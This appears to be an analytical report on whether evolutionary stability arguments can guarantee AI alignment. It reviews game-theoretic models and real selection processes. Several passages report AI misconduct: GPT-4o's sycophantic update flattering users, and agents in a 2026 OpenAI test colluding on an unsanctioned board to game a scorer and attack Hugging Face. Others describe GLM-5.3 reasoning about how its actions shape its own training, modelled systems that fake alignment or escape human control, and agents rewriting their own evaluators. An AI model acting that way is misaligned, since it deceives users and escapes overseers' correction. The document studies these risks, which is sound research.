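In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a judge often picks the better of two responses, so a response's payoff depends on its rival and is not a fixed score. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, models this as a game between two populations of model instances, where each instance is either aligned or misaligned. If only one of the two instances is aligned, it gets 1 − ε and the other gets ε, where ε reflects the judge's errors. If they behave alike,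 they share a payoff of 1.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the judge splits the payoff evenly when the instances behave alike. Against an aligned rival, an aligned instance earns 0.5 and a misaligned one earns 0.1. Against a misaligned rival, an aligned instance earns 0.9 and a misaligned one earns 0.5. Aligned instances earn more in both cases, so both populations become aligned under the replicator dynamics.

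A biased judge can change this. Suppose the judge favors the second model's style so strongly that the second model gets 0.95 when both are aligned. The first model then gets 0.05 if it is aligned but 0.1 if it is misaligned, because the judge occasionally makes errors. Mattsson concludes that the first population becomes misaligned while the second stays aligned.

That is correct for the published payoffs if the judge is fair when both models are misaligned. But Mattsson specifies that the bias applies in that case too. The second model then gains by also becoming misaligned, since it earns 0.95 instead of 0.9. Once it does, the first model does better by being aligned again, so the populations cycle. With these numbers, the first population is about 6 percent aligned on average over a cycle and the second about 94 percent. The broad conclusion therefore holds on average, but neither outcome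 is stable.

### Prices as a test

Buyers can also act as evaluators. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models firms that buy machines. Software divides each machine's output between goods for people and new machines that run the same software. Copying errors sometimes produce a variant that builds slightly more machines and slightly fewer goods.

If buyers can see exactly what the software does, these self-promoting machines sell for less. Firms then have a reason to use them less in production, and the variants die out, so the efficient economy is evolutionarily stable. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of a machine's performance, the efficient economy is unstable, no matter how accurate the signal is. In the only stable outcome, machines produce only machines and people consume nothing.

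This happens because small variants are hard to detect. As a variant's deviation from the efficient design shrinks, its reproductive advantage shrinks, but the penalty from lower prices shrinks faster. Suppose a variant that diverts an extra fraction δ of output gains δ in growth and loses 100δ² through lower prices. It spreads whenever δ is below 0.01. A signal accurate enough to raise the penalty to 10,000δ² would lower that threshold to 0.0001, but not to zero. The continuum of policies discussed earlier had a similar problem, since no positive barrier held against all nearby variants.

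This argument requires arbitrarily small variants. In the illustration, if retraining always changed δ by at least 0.001, the more accurate signal would stop every step away from the efficient design. But real retraining can make very small changes, and these could add up to a large one. The model also has no regulator or developer who could notice the trend and intervene.

### Penalties that reward appearances

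Stronger enforcement can also backfire. Lo and Zhao consider a period when people control which AI systems replicate and penalise any system they judge to be self-directed, meaning one that puts all its resources into its own growth. In their example, evaluators misjudge 10 percent of cases, and helping people reduces a system's growth by 10 percent. A "display" type gives up 15 percent to appear aligned without helping, and an "escape" type gives up 20 percent to replicate outside human control. Neither is penalised. This table gives each type's growth as a fraction of what an unpenalised, self-directed system would achieve.

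| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

The scores are fixed, so the top scorer in each row is an ESS. Compliance wins only when the penalty is between 12.3 and 55.6 percent. Ignoring people wins at lower penalties, and display wins at higher ones because compliant systems lose too much when evaluators penalise them by mistake. Making evaluators more accurate helps compliance more than making the penalty more severe. If evaluators misjudged only 5 percent of cases, compliance would win at any penalty above about 11 percent. But if appearing aligned took less effort than actually helping, compliance would not win at any penalty.

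### Stability in a changing environment

Alignment can have a selective advantage without any penalties in Lo and Zhao's model. Systems in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all. If people prefer to restore systems that helped them, alignment works as insurance. When people offer no other rewards, the share of aligned behaviour that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth is

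p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative and one if it exceeds one. Here p is the chance of a shared failure per AI generation, c is the cost of helping people, and s is the accuracy with which people direct their help (which must be above one half). The last variable, h, is the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to what people can provide.

If failures happen in 5 percent of generations, helping reduces payoff by 10 percent, and people direct help perfectly to systems that cannot restore themselves, selection favours an aligned share of 50 percent. The share falls to 26 percent if the systems have a quarter of people's capacity for restoration, and to zero if they have about 53 percent of it. A stability result calculated while AI systems depended on people would then no longer apply, even if nobody had changed the policies or their payoffs in normal times.

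Selection can change these conditions. Lineages may invest in restoring themselves if that gives better protection than helping people. A growing AI population can also spread a fixed amount of human help over more systems, which raises h. And people who spend effort rewarding aligned systems may do worse than those who let others do it, so accurate targeting can disappear.

Alignment established through control can also erode after the control ends. If people help all systems indiscriminately and alignment reduces growth by 5 percent, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8 percent of its previous value over 50 AI generations. The decline can be slower when alignment still brings some benefit. In three simulated cases, the average aligned share was still at least 87 percent during the first human generation after control ended, though it was heading for 48, 20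 and 38 percent. Measuring alignment soon after a policy change could therefore be misleading about the long-term effect of selection.

### Which results depend on the link between test and value

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) goes further, arguing that stable alignment is impossible for systems with "full reachability", meaning they can change their goals, the rules of selection and their means of replication without restriction. Every stable state of such a system has some way out, so stable alignment requires limits on self-modification. The conclusion is not surprising given such a broad assumption, and it does not establish how likely a system is to leave a stable state or how quickly it would do so.

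Vallier also proves that aligned types die out exponentially when they compete with unaligned ones. The proof assumes that alignment lowers payoff and that selection acts only on payoff. If alignment raised payoff instead, the unaligned types would die out under the same equation.

Several of the other warnings also depend on an assumed gap between what selection rewards and what is good for people. With a perfect correlation, Eicher's populations contain no deceptive beliefs. If deception adds nothing to fitness, Harris's model gives no reason for it to spread. If buyers can read a machine's software, Ely and Szentes's efficient economy is stable. These models show what follows from an imperfect test, but measuring how imperfect real tests are requires evidence from deployments, such as the 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that passed its tests but flattered users.

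Other results hold however score relates to value. A policy with a fixed score is an ESS only if no other policy matches that score, a fragile top scorer can lose to a sturdier rival, and locking leads to the highest reachable fitness. None of them favours aligned policies over misaligned ones, so a developer who improved copying without improving the test could make a misaligned top scorer harder to remove.

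## Observation: how real AI systems are selected and retrained

The six premises of the guarantee describe a large population whose members meet at random, earn payoffs and leave faithful copies. Developers produce and choose real AI systems in at least five ways that resemble this:

- In repeated retraining, a developer updates one model and replaces the old version with the new one.
- In A/B tests, a developer gives two versions to different users and compares the results. Customers then choose among the models on the market.
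- In a self-play league, agents train by playing matches against one another and against stored copies of earlier agents.
- In an archive of self-modifying agents, agents rewrite their own code or instructions, and the archive keeps the resulting versions as starting points for further changes.
- In note-passing, agents leave messages, memories or instructions that other agents read and act on.

None of these processes meets all six premises.

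| Premise | Retraining one model | A/B tests and markets | Self-play leagues | Self-modifying archives | Note-passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The game's payoffs are right | No game | Partly | Yes | Usually no game | Partly |
| 2. Selection follows those payoffs | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| 3. The proof covers every variant | No | No | No | No | No |
| 4. Invaders are rare and come singly | No | Only during the test | Partly | Partly | No |
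| 5. The population is large and meets at random | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| 6. Copies are faithful | No | Yes, within a release | Yes, for frozen copies | Yes, for stored versions | No |

The third row is the same for all five processes because each can produce neural networks or written instructions that nobody listed in advance. The other rows depend on how each process works.

### Retraining a single model

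*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT. Developers train a base model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Developers often test many small adjustments separately and combine them into one updated model. GPT-4o, the default model at the time, had five major updates in about its first year.

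The old and new versions never compete for copies in this process. The old version's share falls from 100 percent to zero because the developer decides to switch everyone to the new one. The ESS criterion and its invasion barrier don't apply here, because there is no population in which the variant's share could grow or shrink through competition.

Within training, selection acts on responses rather than whole policies. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the growth rate of a response's probability is proportional to how far its reward exceeds the average. This is the replicator equation, with responses in place of policies. However, the reward is an external score that doesn't depend on how common other responses are, so the response with the highest reward comes to dominate. If flattering answers earn more reward than candid ones, they become more common even without a rival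 model.

A simple chain of successive models describes retraining better than an invasion does. Suppose each update has a 2 percent chance of making an aligned model misaligned. If nobody corrects the change, the chance that the model is still aligned falls to one half after about 34 updates. If each later update has a 50 percent chance of correcting it, the model is misaligned about 4 percent of the time in the long run. With a 5 percent chance of correction, this rises to about 29 percent. These results depend on how often updates go wrong and how quickly developers notice, and the ESS test includes neither.

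Developers retrain a model to change it, not to copy it faithfully. They also expect their written standards to change. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, OpenAI intends its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to apply up to three months ahead. Forethought still expects the behaviour that developers aim for now to strongly influence much more powerful future models. If that is right, a new model could inherit behaviour from an old one through shared standards, even if developers trained it from scratch. It could also inherit mistakes in those standards.

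### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health. The updated model therefore fits this report's definition of a misaligned variant, and it replaced its predecessor after doing well in user tests.

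The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering response's reward by 1 point, and each of three new signals raises it by 0.4. With one new signal, flattery still loses 0.6 points, and with two it loses 0.2. With all three it gains 0.2, so training starts to favour it. A developer who tested each new signal alone would find no problem. Similarly, in van Damme's game a variant invades by changing two stages at once, so a stability test that changed only one stage at a time could miss it.

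Before the launch, the update did well in most of OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

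An ESS proof for the previous version would not have prevented any of this. Users rated each version mainly on how it treated them, so the versions were competing on nearly fixed scores. In a contest between fixed scores, a policy is stable only if it has the top score. The sycophantic version did better on the measures used to decide the launch, so it would have been harder to replace than the previous version if those measures had remained the only criterion.

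The previous version returned because OpenAI had kept a copy and was willing to act against its own metrics. In the standard model of selection, a policy with no remaining copies can't return unless mutation recreates it. The speed of the correction probably also depended on how obvious the problem was. A model that gave slightly worse financial advice while sounding equally pleasant might have stayed in use much longer.

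OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. These changes alter what selection rewards, but they do not make a particular policy more evolutionarily stable under a given set of payoffs.

### What an A/B test can measure

An A/B test resembles the first part of the ESS test. A small share of users get the new version while everyone else keeps the old one, so the developer learns how the new version does while it is rare. The test gives little evidence about how it would do once everyone had it.

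This matters when AI systems deal with one another. Suppose two assistants that compromise in negotiations earn their users 4 each. An aggressive assistant earns 5 against a compromising one, which earns 1, and two aggressive assistants earn 2 each. If a developer tests the aggressive version on 1 percent of users, it averages 4.97 and the old version averages 3.97. Switching everyone to the aggressive version because it performed better would leave users with 2 each. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a different problem, because it could harm a user regardless of how many other people used the same model.

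The assumption that the new version is rare also fails once that version passes the test, because a developer can go from a small test to a full launch in a day and skip any barrier in between. Gradual rollouts would restore some of this protection if developers compared the versions again at each stage and could detect effects between users.

Markets are somewhat closer to the theory, because customers switch at different times and several models coexist. Every customer of a release also gets the same weights, so copying is faithful. But a few developers control most of the variation, so the number of independent units is small. Prices, marketing and default settings also affect sales, so payoffs from meetings between models at most partly determine which models spread.

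### Self-play leagues

Training leagues come closest to the setting the ESS test assumes. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II in a league that included frozen copies of earlier agents and "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the others. The rules of the game define the payoffs, each agent's results depend on its opponents, and a frozen copy plays exactly like the original. Developers can estimate a payoff table from match results and check whether any agent in the league beats the incumbent.

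Even so, league organisers usually choose the opponents that will teach an agent the most, often ones that beat it, rather than drawing them at random from a large population. In the running example, if meetings are random, A is safe until B reaches 20 percent of the population. But A scores 4 against itself and 1 against B, so if the organisers schedule B for 40 percent of A's matches, A averages only 2.8, while B never averages less than 3. B is then ahead however few copies of it exist. The same happens whenever B takes up more than a third of A's matches.

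Such a schedule makes sense for training because A practises against the opponents that beat it. But a ranking based on these averages would be little help in predicting what would happen outside the league. To test stability, organisers would have to calculate the results of random meetings from the payoff table.

The entry for selection is "partly" for a similar reason. Match results guide training, but the organisers decide which agents to keep, reset or release. They also plan how new agents enter, so they control how rare or common invaders are.

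Exploiters are useful because they actively search for invaders, although a failed search doesn't prove stability. A league selects policies for winning, so certifying a StarCraft policy would show that it is hard to beat at StarCraft but wouldn't measure its effects on people. Testing an aligned assistant this way would require a league whose games included the situations in which misaligned behaviour gives an advantage.

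### Self-modifying agents and their archives

Some AI agents now change themselves. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) define an agent as self-evolving if a measure of success guides its changes, the changes last beyond the current session, and the agent decides when and what to change without human approval at each step. Ordinary retraining fails the last condition because people control the process, and an agent that simply stores every conversation fails the first.

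Lin and colleagues distinguish five kinds of change:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | A model trains on data that it has generated and scored |
| Memory and instructions | An agent stores criticisms of its past attempts |
| Tools | An agent writes functions that it can reuse |
| The agent's own design | An agent rewrites the code that controls it |
| Relations within a group | A group changes which agents communicate |

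Existing research systems cover all five, and Lin and colleagues also study two open-source frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes, so outside developers can run such agents too. This is evidence that self-modification has become easy to obtain, but it doesn't establish what share of working agents modify themselves or how many of those compete to be copied.

Lin and colleagues write one step of the process as

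θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

where θ is the agent's current state (its weights, memory, tools and design), τ is the record of what it did, and r is the feedback it received. In the ESS model, f would stay fixed and lie outside the agent. Here, parts of f can belong to θ. An agent that rewrites its method of proposing changes alters which variants can appear next, and one that rewrites its method of judging them alters what selection rewards. A proof about the original set of variants and payoffs may therefore expire after a single step.

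An archive also changes what replacement means. In the replicator dynamics, a low-scoring variant's share shrinks towards zero, but a system with an archive can keep the variant and use it as a parent later, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one. Suppose an archive holds 19 aligned versions that each score 80 and one misaligned version that scores 40. At each step, the system picks a parent with probability proportional to its score and adds one new version. Even if every new version is aligned and scores 80, the misaligned one has about a 60 percent chance of being picked as a parent at least once in the next 100 steps.

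An archive can keep a bad policy that selection would normally eliminate, and that policy's descendants might score well. An archive also protects a good policy, because developers can return to any stored version. Whether it helps or harms people therefore depends on how the system chooses parents and how developers choose the version to deploy. If every version takes the same fixed tests, there is no game between versions, and developers deploy the one with the highest score.

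### Notes that spread between agents

An idea can spread between AI agents even if no agent copies itself. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

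Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They used the board to share findings, divide up work and ask for help. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined in. According to METR, they realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but believed it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

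False ideas spread along with useful ones. Agents believed that the scorer would check how they had found an answer, although OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. About ten hours after the board began, an early agent passed this belief to a successor along with its research. The successor accepted the belief and assigned work to many other agents, much of it aimed at getting around the nonexistent check. The belief may have spread in a way similar to genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits next to a beneficial one.

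Chassang compares the incident with three conditions for using evolutionary game theory: agents must affect one another and people, their instructions must change over time, and successful agents must be able to spread their changed instructions, in whole or in part. Chassang finds clear counterparts to the first two. On the third, the reports contain no sign that agents fully copied themselves, but ideas and goals did pass between them. Chassang calls these "memes", Richard Dawkins's term for units of culture that spread by imitation, and models the copying of whole agents only because it is simpler.

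The difference matters for the guarantee because an idea can spread while lowering the success of the agents that hold it. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Suppose agents normally solve 60 percent of their tasks, but those that hold a certain idea solve only 50 percent. If each holder's notes lead an average of 1.5 agents in the next batch to adopt the idea, the number of holders grows from 10 to about 76 after five batches. A stability test based on task scores would predict that the idea dies out.

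It isn't clear that a new policy replaced an old one in this incident. A policy covers every situation, including what to do after reading a message from another agent. If we define the policy by the model's weights, the agents that joined were following the policy they already had, in a situation their developers hadn't intended. An ESS certificate for that policy would have protected its tendency to join. If the policy also includes the agent's notes and memory, it changed whenever the agent read something new, and the copies were far from exact.

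Agents running the same task could also respond differently. Chassang quotes one that, in its reasoning, described the activity on the board as clearly unethical and concluded that it would not take part. Developers might therefore be able to train agents to reject such messages more reliably, but they would have to test agents in groups, because tests of isolated agents wouldn't have put them in this situation.

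Chassang compares the notes that agents write to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. Shutting down an agent doesn't remove its notes, so Chassang recommends tracing the files that a misaligned agent created or used and keeping other agents from reading them. Doses of antibiotic too weak to stop ordinary bacteria can favour resistant ones. Similarly, Chassang warns, repeated exposure to weak safeguards could teach agents how to get around them, and notes could then spread the method to other agents.

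### Models that consider their own training

The ESS model also assumes that a policy cannot influence what its successors inherit. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found a possible exception while reviewing tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research. GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally reasoned that its present actions might become training data and shape later behaviour. For example, it considered that reinforcing a misaligned action could make similar actions more likely. It then took this into account when deciding what to do.

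Højmark and Newman weren't trying to produce this reasoning, and it appeared in test environments that didn't mention training or future models. Their best guess is that it grew out of the model's habit of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted. But a misaligned model could use similar reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goals, and pursue them after deployment.

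Even a small influence on inheritance could matter over many rounds of retraining. Suppose an aligned and a misaligned policy have the same test score, and each has a 2 percent chance of turning into the other at every retraining. In the long run, each is in place half the time. If only one of them, whether aligned or misaligned, acts in ways that cut its own chance of changing to 0.2 percent, it will be in place 91 percent of the time. The ESS test would still classify the two policies as neutral variants.

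The finding doesn't establish that any model has changed the outcome of its training this way. To do so, a model would have to predict the effect of its actions correctly, and training would have to reinforce the behaviour it intended. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not just in the finished model, because they consider it most concerning during training.

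### Natural selection or domestication

Researchers also disagree about whether to expect selfish behaviour to evolve through AI development. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that we should. His argument uses three conditions for natural selection proposed by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. AI systems meet all three. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals and to give those agents more and more control. He expects this to favour agents that deceive people and seek power.

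In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, yet people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends mainly on who controls reproduction, and that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild as long as people decide which systems to develop, copy and release.

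They also argue that AI development differs from typical natural selection in other ways. Developers make large, deliberate changes, while biological evolution mostly proceeds by small ones. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so an AI system may have no clear line of descent. Selection on lineages has less effect when useful traits pass freely from one to another.

Competition between companies need not reward dangerous products. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer in a competitive market because passengers cared about safety, regulators demanded it, and accidents damaged airlines' reputations. Nuclear power also became safer. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and its developers understand less about how it works. In their view, this makes AI riskier but doesn't mean that selection will favour selfishness. Plant breeders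 selected for the traits they wanted long before anyone knew about DNA.

The two sides disagree about how large a misaligned variant's advantage will be and how many of its copies people will remove. Suppose the variant would gain 10 percent more copies per round than an aligned one if nobody intervened, and people remove a fraction d of its copies each round. The variant spreads if 1.1 × (1 − d) is greater than 1, so people must remove at least about 9 percent of its copies to stop it. If its advantage were 50 percent, they would have to remove a third. Hendrycks expects competition to increase the advantage and weaken oversight. Boudry and Friederich expect customers and regulators to reduce or even reverse the advantage, and to catch enough harmful variants to stop them from spreading.

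The GPT-4o update supports part of each view. People controlled every step, and a harmful trait still spread because users rewarded it and it scored well on metrics. But people noticed within days and reversed the change. Boudry and Friederich mention that Darwin placed "unconscious selection", in which people keep the individuals they like without planning what the breed will become, between planned breeding and natural selection. This describes the GPT-4o case well, since OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy but the company chose a sycophantic version because its users liked it.

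The Hugging Face incident is harder to fit into domestication. OpenAI started every agent in its test, so it still controlled reproduction in the usual sense, but the behaviour spread anyway through notes. Controlling which models get copied is therefore not enough to control which behaviours spread.

A clever model might hide its selfish goals from the people selecting it, but Boudry and Friederich reply that this seems to assume the selfishness it is supposed to explain. GLM-5.3 partly fits their reply, because it appeared to be protecting its developers' goals rather than selfish ones. But it also reasoned about selection, which farm animals don't do, so if a selfish goal arose by accident in such a model, it might be harder to remove by selection.

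If Hendrycks is right, competitive payoffs largely determine which AI systems spread, so a test of evolutionary stability is relevant to whether a policy will be replaced. But most aligned policies would probably fail the test because misaligned variants would get higher payoffs. Developers and governments would have to change those payoffs, for instance through liability for harm, before anyone could prove that such policies are stable.

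If Boudry and Friederich are right, fitness is whatever the selectors choose to reward, so a guarantee about future AI systems is a prediction about people's future decisions. A developer that wants a different product next year can replace a policy even if a theorem about payoffs between policies shows that it is stable. A stable policy also might not be good for people. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could deliberately breed AI systems to be lethal.

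Both sides agree that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They think AI capable of such evolution may soon emerge. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, reports that they want AI reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control. In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomes their use of evolutionary theory but argues that AI is further from going feral than they suggest.

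An ecosystem of this kind would match the theory better than any of the five processes in the table, because success in competition would directly determine the number of copies. Developers would also be least able to act on a failed test there. A certificate from the breeder stage might no longer apply, because it would describe payoffs that people had set but could no longer enforce. Boudry and Friederich add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors instead of leaving the outcome to blind selection. The guarantee would then depend on what those systems chose to build.
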